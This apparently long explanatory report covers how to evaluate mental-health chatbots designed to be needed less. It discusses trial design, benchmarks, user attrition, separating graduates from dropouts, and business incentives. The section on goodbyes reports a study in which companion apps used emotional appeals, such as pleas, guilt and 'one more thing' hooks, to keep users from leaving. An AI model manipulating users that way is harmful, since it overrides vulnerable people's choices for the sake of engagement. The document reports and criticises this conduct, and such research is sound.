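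Two things could mislead the researchers during the pause. People might move to another chatbot, so the evening survey has to ask about that. They might also be sad to lose the agent, as Kirk's participants were when their month of conversations ended. This sadness may last a few days and doesn't mean they are failing to cope, so the main comparison should use weeks 2 to 4 of the pause. The researchers must still watch for harm from the first day.

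The possible results would lead to different decisions:

| What happens during the pause | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fading users cope better than steady users and about as well as those who kept their agent | Fading prepared people to cope without the agent |
| Both paused groups cope about as well as those who kept their agent | Fading made little difference, and neither group needed the agent in those weeks |
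| Both paused groups cope worse than those who kept their agent | The agents were still doing work that people couldn't yet do |
| Fading users cope worse than steady users | The agent withdrew help too soon or taught less |

The trial wouldn't show whether either agent is better than no agent. That would take another group that never gets an agent, perhaps with a book club like the one in the Rosie trial.

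### How many people the trial needs

A small effect in this kind of research is about 0.2 standard deviations. In Hoeberichts's study, scores on the Coping Self-Efficacy Scale had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a small effect would be about 3.6 points out of 130. Owen would gain roughly that much by raising four of his answers by one point each.

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is:

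n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people needed in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. If d is 0.2, each group needs 393 people.

The trial needs fewer people if its analysis adjusts for their starting scores. Someone who coped well in January will probably also cope fairly well in April, and removing the predictable part of the April scores makes the agent's effect easier to detect. If the correlation between the two scores is r, the formula's result is multiplied by 1 − r². If we assume a correlation of 0.6, it falls from 393 to 252.

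The number of people to recruit also depends on how many stop answering. Tong's chatbot group lost 27% of its participants in a month, and Hull and colleagues calculated what their study could detect if it lost 25% or 45%. The table uses Hull's two loss rates and assumes four equal groups.

| What the researchers want to detect | Needed in each group at the end | Total to recruit if 25% are lost | Total to recruit if 45% are lost |
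|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference between the two paused groups | 393 | 2,096 | 2,860 |
| The same, allowing for starting scores | 252 | 1,344 | 1,836 |
| Whether the pause hurts steady users slightly more than fading users | 785 | 4,188 | 5,712 |

The last row needs twice as many people per group because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. A trial that follows people for more than eight months should plan for the heavier loss, so about 1,850 recruits is a reasonable target for the main question. This is feasible because Kirk's experiment and the Mindsurf trial each had around 2,000 participants. Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision, but it doesn't correct bias if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Researchers should therefore pay participants to answer surveys whether or not they still use the agent.

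### What benchmarks of support agents score

Developers want results sooner than a trial of this length can provide them, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Some test whether a model remembers facts from long conversations, and others test how well it comforts someone in a short one. The paper's own benchmark, also called LifeSide, contains 2,000 invented people, each with two to three years of events, relationships and worries.

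In the part about emotional companionship, the tested agent talks to a language model that plays one of these people. The simulated person has hidden thoughts and doesn't say everything. A second language model, which can see those thoughts, then scores the conversation on six qualities:

- empathy with the person's distress;
- recognising its causes in earlier events;
- fitting the support to the person's character;
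- helping them towards a calmer state and a clearer idea of how to cope;
- respecting their choice about what to disclose;
- working with them in a way that can continue.

The nine models that worked from the raw conversation history averaged 28.65% on this part, and the best scored 36.59%. Most were smaller, cheaper models, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do. Wu and colleagues also found that tools for retrieving old conversations could make empathy and help with regulation worse, which matters to designers who want an agent to remember what worked last time.

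The fourth quality is the closest to teaching someone to cope, but the judge looks for it only within the conversation. LifeSide also writes the events of the person's life before the tested agent joins, so an agent that helps a student prepare for exams in March doesn't make the student any better prepared for the next ones.

This limitation affects any score based only on replies. The agent's effect on Owen is the change in how he copes, minus the change that would have happened without the agent. Neither is in the reply. Two people can get identical advice, and one may practise it for a month while the other forgets it the same day. Wang proves that the same is true of whole sessions.

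Developers could simulate a user whose coping ability grows with practice, much as Macina's tutor taught a simulated student. They would have to decide how fast that ability grows, whether comfort slows its growth and how much of it remains after a bad week. Agents that suited those assumptions would score best on the benchmark, but the trial with a pause is meant to test those same assumptions.

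Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad versions early. An agent that misses obvious distress or takes over every decision in a simulation shouldn't be tried on 1,850 people. A company can run its candidate agents through LifeSide in a few days, choose the two it wants to compare and then start recruiting participants.

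## Telling graduation apart from dropout in usage data

Participants in a trial have agreed to answer surveys, but ordinary customers usually stop opening the app without explanation, and the company has to work out why. Owen's record shows several sessions a week in January, one a week in March, a brief rise in May and none since the end of June. Suppose two more users, Tom and Ines, have the same record. Owen stopped because he can handle his meetings. Tom now calls in sick on Mondays, and Ines talks to ChatGPT every Sunday night because she finds it more useful. Only Owen has graduated, but nobody could pick him out from the dates and lengths of the sessions.

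A company that treats all silence the same way will count either Owen among the agent's failures or Tom among its successes.

### Attrition and its causes

Researchers call the loss of users over time attrition. Gunther Eysenbach's 2005 paper *The Law of Attrition* is named for his observation that a substantial share of people in any trial of an online health programme stop using it or leave the trial. Only 12 of 1,161 people completed a 12-week programme for panic disorder. Of 19,607 casual visitors to MoodGYM, a website that teaches CBT for depression, 97 finished all five modules. In a MoodGYM trial where research assistants contacted the participants, 41 of 182 participants finished them.

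Eysenbach distinguished people who stop using a programme (nonusage attrition) from people who stop answering the researchers (dropout attrition). "Loss to follow-up" is a clearer name for the second group, because Owen could ignore a survey and still be a graduate. Eysenbach expected people who stop using a programme to stop answering soon afterwards, since both come from losing interest. This is a problem for evaluating an agent meant to be needed less, because the people who have stopped using it are the ones whose coping matters most, and they are the hardest to survey.

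He also thought the shape of the curve might suggest why people leave. If the same proportion of the remaining users leaves each week, people seem to be leaving at random. If almost everyone stays for a while and then many leave, curiosity may have kept them until the programme disappointed them. A steep early fall followed by a flat line suggests that many of the people who signed up were a poor fit for the programme.

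A retention curve counts everyone who leaves in the same way, whatever their reason. Suppose companies A and B each lose 10% of their remaining users every week. At company A, 8% leave because they can cope and 2% for other reasons, while at company B the figures are reversed. After ten weeks, both have 35% of their users left and their curves are identical, but of every 100 people who started, 52 have graduated from A's agent and 13 from B's.

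Eysenbach took two reasons for leaving from research on how innovations spread. People become disenchanted, or they find a replacement, as Ines did. Neither reason describes Owen. *The Law of Attrition Revisited* (Christensen and Mackinnon, 2006) added a third possibility, that people leave because they got what they came for. Christensen and Mackinnon borrowed a term from research on online courses and wrote that "Dropouts may well be e-attainers". A teenager who learns from one module that her "lousy feelings" have a name may not need the other four. Christensen and Mackinnon didn't count how many people left for this reason. In their own trial of MoodGYM, people who had chosen to do all five modules kept going longer than others, but almost everyone in every group had stopped after the third.

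### Leaving when one is well enough

Psychotherapy offers better evidence that some people stop because they have improved. *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,472 primary care clients who had started with clinical levels of distress, and found that those who attended more sessions were less likely to recover. Of those who attended one session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve.

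Barkham and colleagues suggest that clients end therapy once they reach a "good enough level". People who improve quickly leave early, so the clients still attending at session twelve are mostly those who improve slowly, and therapy probably wasn't making them worse. On this model, a short period of use can be a good sign, and long use may mean that someone is still struggling.

Barkham's clients had all agreed planned endings with their therapists, so the model may not apply to a company whose users leave quickly, however tempting the company finds it. Tom's departure is more like that of a client who stops turning up. A similar problem affects a larger British study in which 60% of patients recovered. *Duration of psychotherapy has little association with outcome* points out that this study left out 4,716 patients whose endings were unplanned, even though they had filled in the questionnaire.

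An agent can make its usage data easier to interpret by offering planned endings. If Owen agrees in June that he is finished and explains how he now handles meetings, his silence in July is much stronger evidence of graduation than Tom's.

### How many people stay

The newest summary of trials is a November 2025 meta-analysis of 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. In it, 92.4% of people offered an app started using it (AJMC, 2025). About 61.8% used it as intended, and 28.4% did not complete the final assessment, according to Scimex's *Only 2/3 of people actually use the apps they activate*. Fewer people dropped out of trials with reminders, human contact and no gamification.

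Use outside trials is usually much lower. The investigators, quoted by HCPLive (2025), warn that people who join trials are more motivated, and that uptake outside trials has been as low as 2% in some countries. *Comparison of Trial Participants and Open Access Users*, an older study of a website promoting exercise, found that the median length of use was 290 days for trial participants and 0 days for members of the public.

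*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, by McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, provides some of the newest figures on agents built on language models. It covers 5,082 paying American users of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men, from October 2024 to March 2026. Of these users, 30.6% had only one session with the app's agent and 25.0% had ten or more, yet the return rate from one session to the next was 92.6%.

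These figures are compatible because the return rate counts sessions rather than people. Someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns, while someone who tries the agent once adds only one non-return, so a few heavy users can produce a high rate. McAlister and colleagues, whose company works for Mental, acknowledge that frequent return may reflect overreliance rather than skill building. They had no validated measure of how users were doing, so the single-session users could include both e-attainers and people who found the agent useless.

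### Where Ash's users went

The ten-week study of 305 adults who used Ash is more informative because it recorded symptoms as well as use. The table shows figures from *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with time converted to minutes a week. The last column divides the average for all users by the share who were active.

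| Weeks | Held at least one session | Minutes a week, all users | Minutes a week, active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 97% | 124 | 128 |
| 3–4 | 84% | 72 | 85 |
| 5–6 | 71% | 47 | 66 |
| 7–10 | 43% | 14 | 33 |

By the end, more than half the users had stopped talking to Ash, and the rest talked to it about a quarter as much as at the start. Average symptoms still improved by week 6 and stayed lower at week 10, with depression scores falling from 15.5 to 10.8 and then 10.2, and anxiety scores from 13.1 to 9.5 and then 9.4. But Hull and colleagues classed 48.2% of users as non-responders, whose symptoms barely changed, and the other 51.8% as improving gradually or rapidly.

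The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, written by a consultant to Ash's maker, says that users "naturally disengaged after improvement". This was true of some users, since 22.3% of those who stopped before week 6 had already improved. The rest had no recorded improvement when they left.

About 174 people were silent in weeks 7 to 10, but there were only 147 non-responders, so at least about 27 of the silent users must have been improvers. All 158 improvers could have been among them.

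| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most silent users had recovered | Average gains held, and some people left after improving | Most early leavers had not improved when they stopped |
| Nearly all silent users had given up | Almost half of all users were non-responders | At least 27 silent users were improvers |
| Some had recovered and many had given up | Everything above | None, but the proportions are unknown |

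A mix of graduation and dropout best fits the data. The stable averages don't establish the proportion of each, because only 160 people answered the survey at week 10. About 131 people were still active then. If all of them answered, only 29 answers came from silent users, and the average could have stayed stable even if most of the silent users who didn't answer had relapsed.

The sample also left out many of the people who gave up earliest. Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 records but included only people with at least one follow-up measurement. Someone who tried Ash twice, disliked it and ignored the next survey isn't among the 305. The 97% in the table is therefore not a retention rate for everyone who installs the app. Dividing 305 by 1,808 wouldn't give that rate either, because the researchers also excluded people whose symptoms were too mild or whose risk was too high.

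The Ash study also had no control group, so Ash may not have caused the gains even among users who improved. Users' depression scores fell by 5.3 points in ten weeks, not much more than the 4.22-point fall in eight weeks among people on the Therabot trial's waiting list, though the two samples differed.

Among people who improved, using Ash on more days in a two-week period went with a slightly larger fall in depression, while among non-responders it went with slightly less improvement. This counts against assuming that people who use an agent less are doing better. But it doesn't rule out graduation, since someone could use Ash heavily, improve and then leave. Hull and colleagues also formed the groups partly from changes in depression, which may explain some of the difference between them.

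### A procedure for classifying leavers

A company can tell graduation from dropout more reliably than Hull's data allow if it plans ahead for users who go silent. The steps below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them together.

1. **Define graduation before looking at the data.** For Owen's app, it could mean that for 60 days he uses the agent at most a fifth as much as at his peak, meets at least two difficult situations, and handles them alone or with other people. The company should also define maintenance use and dropout, and keep a category for people it can't classify. The choice of measure matters a great deal. By week 6, 33.5% of Ash's users reported completely achieving their goals and only 4.6% reported no progress, although almost half were non-responders. A company that picked its definition after seeing those figures could choose a flattering one.

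2. **Decide how long a silence has to last.** Users of Mental's agent who came back at all had an average gap of 13 days between sessions. If someone with that average returns at random moments, about one gap in ten will be longer than 30 days, and one in a hundred longer than 60. So 30 days would wrongly classify many people as having left. The real gaps vary more than this simple model assumes, and the company should use each person's own habits where it can.

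3. **Combine four kinds of evidence.** These are the person's last known state, the agent's estimate of their skill, the shape of the decline in use, and the reason they gave for leaving. All four can mislead. A good last week may be luck, for example, and a gradual decline may be boredom.

4. **Follow up a random sample of leavers.** The company asks how they handled their last difficult moment, using the same questions as for current users. It then checks how often its labels were right. If only half the people it had called graduates are coping, the labels need correcting before anyone reports them.

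The table applies the procedure to the three users with identical records.

| Evidence | Owen | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known state | Calm after two difficult meetings | Panicked, then missed a meeting | No change for a month |
| Estimated skill | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Shape of decline | Gradual, with a rise in May | The same | The same |
| Stated reason | "I ring a colleague now" | None | "It kept telling me to breathe" |
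| Label before follow-up | Probable graduate | Unknown | Probable dropout |
| What follow-up finds | He copes | He avoids Mondays | She relies on ChatGPT |

Tom starts as unknown because nobody has asked him. His last session was worrying, but he might have found a therapist the following week.

The list of reasons users can give for leaving should include more than "I'm better" and "it didn't help". EMARKETER's *AI will power the next phase of health app growth* mentions people who leave health apps because they reached their goal and others who leave because constant tracking stresses them. The list should also include cost, privacy, switching to another chatbot and feeling too unwell to continue. If a user says they feel too unwell, the agent should offer help as well as record the answer.

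### People who come back

People who return to the app need their own category. Owen, for example, managed alone in April and went back for a single booster session in May. If the company marks him as active again, it loses the evidence that he had managed alone, but marking him as a failed graduate would treat one session as a relapse.

The company should therefore record each period of silence separately, along with how and why it ended. A person may come back because the old problem returned, a new one arose, or they enjoy the conversation. The company should also record what happens after the return, since Owen needed one reminder and left again, while someone else might resume daily use for months.

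Some people return only because the company contacted them. In the study of the exercise website, emails sent after nine and ten months brought back a relatively high proportion of trial participants. A follow-up survey could do the same, so the company should mark any return in the days after it as prompted. The survey message should ask how the person is without inviting them to start again. The company can also miss returns when people use more than one account. Christensen and Mackinnon describe people who prefer not to be tracked and register under a new name at each visit, so one regular user looks like several dropouts.

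### How much the missing answers matter

Most people who leave won't reply to a survey. Suppose 100 people have left, 40 answer, and 24 of those 40 are well by the company's definition. The company might report that 60% of the people who left are well, but this assumes that those who didn't answer are doing as well as those who did.

Without that assumption, the data give only a range. If none of the 60 is well, the total is 24. If all of them are, it is 84. In general, if *a* is the share of leavers who answer and *p* is the share of those answering who are well, then:

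lowest possible share = a × p

highest possible share = a × p + (1 − a)

Here *a* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.6, so the range runs from 0.24 to 0.84. Its width is always 1 − *a*, the share who didn't answer. Surveying 10,000 leavers instead of 100 would not narrow the range if 40% still answered.

Researchers often report something close to the low end. Eysenbach describes how researchers using an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they started in, assume that people lost to follow-up had negative or neutral outcomes. That protects against exaggerated claims, but it would count Owen as a failure if he ignored the survey. A company should publish both ends of the range and the number of people it couldn't reach. Eysenbach (2006), in a reply also called *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, complained that researchers sometimes seemed to hide their attrition figures, and wanted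 them stated in the abstract.

### Phoning a random sample

The company can narrow the range by picking 20 of the 60 people who didn't answer at random and trying hard to reach them. It contacts them by phone, letter or text at different times of day and offers to pay them for answering. Users should have agreed to such contact when they signed up. The callers need training and a way to get someone urgent help, because some of the people they reach will be in distress.

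Suppose the company reaches 16 of the 20, and 4 of the 16 are well. The 4 it doesn't reach may or may not be well, so between 4 and 8 of the 20 are well, or 20% to 40%. Because the company chose the 20 at random, it can estimate that roughly the same share of all 60 are well, or about 12 to 24 people. Adding the 24 from the original survey gives 36 to 48.

| What the company knows | Leavers who are well, out of 100 |
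|---|---|
| 40 survey answers | 24 to 84 |
| 16 more answers to a general reminder, 4 of them well | 28 to 72 |
| 16 answers from a random 20, 4 of them well | About 36 to 48 |

Sixteen extra replies to a general reminder help much less, because the people who answer can't be taken to represent those who don't, so we still don't know what happened to the other 44.

The last row also has a margin of error, because a different random 20 would have given a different result. With so few people, a rough 95% margin widens the range to between 27 and 59. If a company with 1,000 leavers phoned 200 of its 600 non-responders and got the same proportions, the range would be about 33% to 51%. Phoning more people shrinks the margin of error, but the remaining gap narrows only if the company reaches a larger share of the people it tries to phone.

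### What weighting can repair

Statisticians can also adjust for some groups answering more often than others. Suppose half of the 100 leavers were doing well when the agent last asked them and half were doing badly.

| Last known state | Leavers | Answered | Well, among those who answered | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 35 |
| Poor | 50 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 15 |
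| Total | 100 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 50 |

People who left in a good state were three times as likely to answer as those who left in a poor state, which made the leavers as a whole look healthier than they were. Weighting corrects this by counting each answer from someone who left in a poor state as five people, and each answer from someone who left in a good state as about 1.7. This lowers the estimated share of leavers who were well from 60% to 50%. But the new estimate depends heavily on the ten people who answered after leaving in a poor state. If one more of them had been well, it would have been 5 points higher.

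Weighting works if, among people with the same last known state, those who answer are doing as well as those who don't. This is a version of the missing-at-random assumption. Christensen and Mackinnon explain that it assumes the cause of the dropout is in the data the researchers already have and doesn't depend on the missing answer.

How people are coping often affects whether they answer the survey. Tom may ignore it because he is ashamed of missing work, while Owen may ignore it because he hardly thinks about the app any more. Shame would make the survey results too optimistic and forgetting would make them too pessimistic, and we can't tell from the 40 answers which is more common. Recording more about people before they leave helps only if it captures why they don't answer.

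Hull and colleagues relied on the same assumption to model their users' progress. They checked whether people who missed surveys had started with different symptoms or had different scores when last measured, and found no clear difference. That is reassuring about the period before those people stopped answering surveys, but the check would miss someone whose depression returned in week 8, after their last survey.

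The phone calls directly test the weighted estimate. That estimate, 50, implies that 26 of the 60 people who didn't answer are well, while the calls suggest between 12 and 24. With only 20 people in the sample, this difference could easily be due to chance. If it persisted in a much larger sample, the company should lower its estimate to match the calls and ask the people it reached why they hadn't answered the first time.

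## Weighing graduation against keeping users

Phoning former customers to find out whether they have graduated costs money and brings none in. A company that charges by the month loses the same income whether a user leaves because he can cope or because he is avoiding something difficult. Investors who value the company by its active users will count both departures as losses. A company whose income or valuation depends on active users therefore loses more the faster its agent teaches people to cope without it.

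### What a graduate costs

Suppose an app costs $15 a month. Owen graduates after 4 months, having paid $60. Another user learns nothing and leaves after 14 months, having paid $210. The company has taken in $150 more from the person it helped less. If each month of use costs the company $5 in computing and safety staff, the difference in profit is $100.

The table shows what would make up the full $150.

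| Source of extra income | What it has to bring in per graduate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 2.5 new customers who pay $60 each | Few people want to tell friends that they needed help with panic |
| Paid return | 10 later months at $15, such as two a year for five years | The company earns more when people relapse |
| Yearly fee for keeping the user's record and booster sessions available | $30 a year for five years | Some people pay only because they forget to cancel |
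| Fee from an employer or insurer for each verified recovery | $150, or $250 if only 60% of graduates can be verified | Some people would have recovered anyway |

Referrals bring in more money if the new customers also graduate and refer others. If each graduate brings in r new graduates on average, the total revenue is $60 + $60r + $60r² + ..., or $60 ÷ (1 − r). That reaches $210 when r is about 0.71, so 71 new customers for every 100 graduates would be enough. But these have to be in addition to the customers that dependent users would refer, so referrals don't close the gap if dependent users recommend the app just as often.

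A recovery fee is expensive for whoever pays it. If half the graduates would have recovered without the app, a fee averaging $150 per graduate costs $300 for each recovery the app caused. An employer might still consider that cheap compared with months of sick leave. A company would probably need a mixture, such as $60 from one referred customer, a total of $30 from two later months and a $60 recovery fee.

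### When keeping users serves the aim

People can't learn a skill from an app they abandon in the first week, so at the start both the company and the user benefit if the user stays. Suppose an app charges $15 a month and, of 100 people who sign up, 60 leave within a month, 30 graduate after four months and 10 stay dependent for 14 months. The three groups pay totals of $900, $1,800 and $2,100. If the company helped all ten dependent users graduate at month four, it would lose $1,500. It could earn that back by getting 34 of the 60 early leavers to stay until they graduate, since each would pay another $45. A company worried about the cost of graduation should therefore look first at how many users leave early.

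Headspace, the meditation app company, seems to have reduced such losses by redesigning its chatbot, Ebb. In *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, Callahan, Tanner and colleagues report that 28.5% of people who used the first version completed two sessions within seven days, compared with 50.8% for a second version with better memory and more flexible conversation. Coming back once in a week is not a sign of dependence. The new design may not explain the whole difference, because Headspace didn't randomly assign people to the versions and opened the second one to more members.

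A company can therefore treat retention as a good sign until the agent first offers to reduce its help. After that, retention can be a good or bad sign, because the people who stay include some who enjoy using the agent, like Maureen, and others who are stuck.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps sold premium features, and some also carried advertising. In those five, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to hold the user. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going, while others hinted at something the user would miss.

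Flourish, the sixth app, never did this. But De Freitas has a stake in Flourish, and two of the authors judged the replies, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. The business model doesn't explain everything, since the rate was 59% for PolyBuzz but only 13.5% for Chai, and both carried advertising. A language model may produce clingy characters without anyone asking for them, but a company that judges its product by how long people use it has little reason to remove them.

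In one experiment to test the effects of these replies, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye, and the team randomly varied the companion's answer.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Average time people then stayed | Messages they then sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
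| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

People stayed because they were curious about the "one more thing" or annoyed enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they were leaving. In the paper's abstract, the increase in engagement is up to 14 times, but the largest increase in time was 82 seconds. The experiment shows that the appeals delay an exit, but not that they create dependence, because nobody measured whether people came back the next day. A delay can still matter if Owen says goodbye two minutes before his meeting.

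In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after the plea. After "one more thing" it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell. Because the tactic that held people longest didn't detectably increase their stated likelihood of quitting, De Freitas and colleagues think it could escape scrutiny. Designers should ban it rather than rely on complaints to reveal it, and the agent should say goodbye when the user does.

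Flourish has milder ways of bringing people back. It has badges and streaks, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* also describes daily reminders that users can switch on. Flourish is a public benefit company, a business whose legal purpose includes some public good, and it sold no premium features when De Freitas's team tested it. So badges, streaks and reminders don't always come from a need for subscription income. They may also help people practise often enough to learn, and the students who had the app reported small gains in well-being.

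The streak becomes a problem later because it doesn't count a week in which Owen managed without the app, so it should end when the app stops sending reminders. The app could keep the badges but change what earns them. In February he might earn one for practising his breathing, and in April for getting through a meeting with his phone in the drawer.

### What different payers reward

Changing who pays can close the gap between $60 and $210, but every arrangement distorts something.

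| Way of paying | What earns the company more | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Each extra month | Help fades late, and cancelling is awkward |
| Advertising | Each extra minute | Conversations drag on |
| Employer or insurer, per person covered | More contracts | The company profits if few people use the app |
| Employer or insurer, per active user | Each person who opens the app | Reminders go to people who no longer need it |
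| Fixed-length prescription | Each new or repeat prescription | The company has little reason to care what happens once it has been paid |
| Payment by outcome | Each good score | The company picks easy patients and takes credit for natural recovery |

Germany has the most experience with prescriptions. Since 2020 its public health insurers have paid for approved digital health applications, which doctors prescribe for a limited period, usually 90 days. According to GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' association, patients received about 690,000 of them in 2025 at a cost of more than €170 million. The prices set by makers averaged €544, and negotiated prices averaged €227. Even the negotiated price is more than the dependent user in the example pays in 14 months. A company paid this way can afford to let Owen finish, though it would still earn more if he renewed.

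These payments used to depend little on how patients did. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), written by lawyers who advise health companies, explains that at least 20% of the price must now depend on performance. At a price of €227, that would be at least €45. Since July 2026, makers have had to collect data on satisfaction, patients' health, minutes of use per week and how many patients stop.

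The reported data could make an agent that fades look unsuccessful. If Owen uses it for an hour a week in January and five minutes a week in March, average use will be low, and the number of patients who stop doesn't separate graduates from dropouts. But makers must also justify the weekly use they recommend and state a minimum and maximum length of treatment. A company whose agent fades should explain there that use is meant to fall.

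The health and satisfaction surveys are voluntary, which VDGH, a German industry association, says distorts the results in its parliamentary lobby register entry, *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026). The association has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right about the risk, since people who are doing well may be more willing to answer. Covington doubts that the new data will improve the apps much, but expects the data to affect prices.

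### Medicare pays for symptom scores

In July 2026, the United States began testing payment by outcome in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allows up to $180 ($15 a month) for a patient's first year of care for depression or anxiety and up to $90 for a following year. The agency holds back half of its share until the year ends, and an organisation receives the full amount only if at least half its patients meet their targets. For someone who starts with a depression score of 10 or more, the target is a fall of 5 points.

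Parts of this design suit an agent that plans to be needed less. Someone who starts a year with a score below 10 meets the target by staying below 10, so the scheme can pay for holding steady. Patients who leave or can't be reached count as failures, which stops an organisation from hiding them. But someone like Owen, who gets better and ignores the last questionnaire, also counts as a failure for the company that helped him.

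Other parts pull the wrong way:

- An organisation can report success after about six months, but it gets paid for the remaining months only if it continues to provide care. Occasional check-ins are enough, so this encourages light maintenance more than heavy use. It still makes a clean ending cost money.
- A patient who gets worse after an early success still counts as a success, although the agency monitors the later scores.
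- Once half the patients have met their targets, the organisation earns nothing more by helping the rest.
- The agency can cut payments if too many patients get certain services from other providers, such as a psychiatric evaluation. That could discourage an agent from sending someone to a psychiatrist.

Some patients would also meet the 5-point target with no help at all, since people on the Therabot trial's waiting list improved by nearly that much on average. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency may randomly put a small share of applicants in a control group. That should show whether the scheme as a whole works, but it doesn't correct each company's pay for recoveries it didn't cause. And because the scheme pays for symptom scores, a company could earn the full amount for patients who feel better but still can't manage without its agent.

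The payments may also be too small. Anh Kremer, an executive at a mental health provider in Minnesota, told Becker's Behavioral Health (*‘The economics just don’t work’*) that she had welcomed the scheme until she saw the rates. Her company employs clinicians, who cost more per patient than software, so low rates could draw in chatbot companies and keep out the human services that some patients need, though it is too early to know.

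### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot's app, which taught people to cope and charged no subscription, closed on 30 June 2025, after the company had raised $123 million. New Atlas could find no official reason when the news came out. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, later told the health news site STAT that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical products in the United States. Woebot also wanted to add language models, but the FDA had no guidance on how to test products built on them. If Darcy's account is right, the closure doesn't prove that teaching people to cope is unprofitable.

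Darcy didn't say that users had learned to cope and left, so the closure isn't evidence that graduation ruins a company. Even if she had, a founder's account is probably incomplete. But the closure does show a problem with the alternatives to subscriptions. A company that doesn't charge its users needs an insurer, employer or investor to pay, and insurers may want official approval that costs more than a young company can afford. Nine people stayed on to build a new product that would avoid FDA regulation.

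Woebot handled closing its app fairly well. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported the closure two months in advance, and users could download their conversations until the last day.

### What developers say they optimise for

Few developers say they want people to spend as long as possible with a chatbot. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people leave having done what they came for. In the same post, it said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. These two measures agree for someone who writes code every day but conflict for Owen, who did what he came for and didn't return. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, which is closer to the right aim but much harder to measure.

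Headspace's stated aim differs from what it measures. Callahan and colleagues, who work there, write that treatment should give people skills that last beyond it, and they criticise general chatbots for encouraging dependence. Yet they compare the two versions of Ebb by how often people returned and how many conversations got a thumbs up (90.4% for the first and 93.5% for the second). Neither figure measures whether anyone gained a lasting skill. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, Headspace's chief clinical officer says that Ebb has a 30-minute limit to prevent dependency. The limit would stop a three-hour conversation at night, but Owen could still use Ebb for ten minutes every Monday for years.

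Slingshot, which makes Ash, says it doesn't want to build a companion, but it has to justify $93 million from investors. One of those investors told Tech Brew that Slingshot's advantage is the data it has assembled. If conversations make a company valuable, it has a reason to keep people talking even when its app is free. This doesn't prove that the founders are insincere, but their aims will be easier to believe when they publish how many former users can cope.

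### Which measure wins

A company has to settle conflicts between measures before it sees any results, because afterwards someone will always have a reason to prefer the number that went up. The rules here are a proposal. When two measures disagree, the one higher on this list should win:

1. Serious harm, including harm to small groups of users.
2. What the user has chosen, such as company without lessons.
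3. Whether users can cope without the agent at a fixed time after they start, for those who want to learn.
4. Relief, as long as it stays above the agreed minimum.
5. Retention and revenue.

Revenue comes last but still matters, since a bankrupt company can't support its users. The company should use revenue to choose between versions that do equally well on every higher priority. If the best version loses money, the company can raise the price, look for a different payer, or close with proper notice.

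The rules matter most in an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the results. Suppose it tests a friendly message sent every evening. The coping figures come from a survey that 1,000 people in each group answered at ten weeks.

| | Current version | With evening message |
|---|---|---|
| Still subscribed after four months | 40% | 46% |
| Handled their last difficult event without the agent | 34% | 30% |

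The message shouldn't launch on this evidence, although most companies would launch it because subscriptions clearly rose and the fall in coping could be chance. Coping fell by 4 points with a margin of error of about 4, so the true effect could be anything from no loss to a loss of 8 points. Finding no significant harm is a poor standard, since a small test can easily miss real harm. The company should decide in advance what loss it has to rule out, say 5 points, which this test can't do. If the message made no difference to coping, a test with about 1,400 answers per group would have a good chance of showing that the loss is smaller than 5 points.

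Nobody can run a ten-week test for every change of wording. The company can reserve it for changes to reminders, rewards, memory, warmth, prices and the way conversations end. For these, a short test may be enough to reject a version but never to approve one. Before launch, the report should contain:

- results for everyone assigned to each version, including those who left;
- coping without the agent, with the lowest and highest values that the missing answers allow;
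- serious incidents, and results for users at higher risk;
- retention before and after the first planned reduction in help, reported separately;
- how many people stayed after saying goodbye, and how many returned only after a message from the company;
- the expected effect on revenue, so that everyone knows what the company would give up.

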